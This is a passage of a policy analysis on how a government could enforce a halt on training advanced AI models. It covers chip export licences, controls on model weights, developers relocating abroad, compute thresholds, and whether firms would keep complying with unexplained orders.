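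The new rule adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying users with American headquarters if the exporter reports the transaction, so it doesn't prevent an American developer from training a model overseas. A developer that moved its headquarters to escape a halt could lose this exemption, and if it stayed, the exporter's reports would show where its new chips went. Officials could enforce a halt in a similar way, by requiring a licence for chips in any data centre that trains a prohibited model.

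Taking an unfinished model abroad might also require permission. In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. The department later said it would not enforce some of the rule's requirements, but the June order to Anthropic shows it can restrict a particular model by letter.

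Some researchers would probably be willing to move, and many AI companies employ people from all over the world. But the US government can restrict what Americans do abroad, as it did in October 2022 for Americans helping certain Chinese chip factories. Most investors would presumably oppose a move that put their company in open conflict with the government. An American developer trying to escape a halt would have Kaspersky's problem in reverse, because American courts could still reach its executives and shareholders after it moved its servers.

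Relocation is therefore more plausible for a small developer that rents its computers, or for a company that expects a halt and builds its next data centre elsewhere. An international halt would leave fewer countries to move to, if the countries with enough chips joined it. Secret evidence could make such a halt hard to negotiate. Even Britain, a close American ally, did not fully ban Huawei after reportedly seeing American intelligence about the company.

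### Halts with a numerical threshold

A government might define a halt by the amount of computing power used in training, because officials can count chips more easily than they can measure danger. Developers would then put their effort into whatever was still legal, as Nvidia did when it designed a chip just below the export limits. Some of that work, such as studying the faults of existing models, could make AI safer, but other work might advance the abilities that worried officials while staying under the computing limit.

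If officials keep secret why they chose the threshold, even a developer that wants to cooperate can't tell which of its lawful projects would defeat the halt's purpose. Officials could often give enough of the reason without exposing a source, for example by saying that they were worried about cyberattacks. Embedded evaluators could also check what a project is for, as well as whether it stays under the limit.

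If the terms of a halt were unclear, a cautious company might overcomply, much as Synopsys did when it stopped its Chinese sales. The company might stop small experiments, updates to models already on sale and repairs to safeguards, which would make existing products less safe.

### Dependence or erosion

One reason to expect large developers to comply with a halt is that they depend on governments for contracts, chip licences, visas and permission to build data centres. The chip companies, Anthropic and OpenAI all seem to have complied with the restrictions on their products, whatever they thought of the reasons. The largest training runs also need big, expensive sites, whose owners would have their own reasons to obey. If the penalty were large and likely enough, a developer would comply regardless of its opinion of the evidence. Some developers might welcome a halt that also bound their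 rivals, since their leaders say that competition keeps them from slowing down alone.

The counterargument is that companies learn from how earlier orders turned out. Anthropic's tests of weaker models, the quick withdrawal of the chip-design letters and the abandoned claim about backdoors in Claude have already given them reasons for doubt.

The earlier example shows how quickly such experiences could change a firm's decision. Suppose a firm thinks its government is equally likely to be the careful one, with 25% of its orders unfounded, or the careless one, with 40% unfounded. It puts p at 0.675 and barely complies, at 301. If one order turns out to be unfounded, p falls to 0.66 and the firm refuses the next one, at 299. Seeing one order proved well founded would have raised p only to 0.68. With these numbers, it takes two well-founded orders to offset one unfounded order, and officials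 who never disclose their evidence may get no credit for the well-founded ones.

Companies as exposed as Anthropic and OpenAI would probably still obey a first halt, at least for a few weeks. The June order and the GPT-5.6 preview each ended within three weeks, so neither shows what a developer would do in the tenth month of a halt, after a foreign rival had released a better model. Even then, a company with so much to lose would be unlikely to defy the halt openly. It would be more likely to sue, read the threshold narrowly, plan its next data centre abroad, or stop volunteering its models for government testing. None of these would violate the halt, so officials could lose the cooperation they need to find the next danger even if every company complied.
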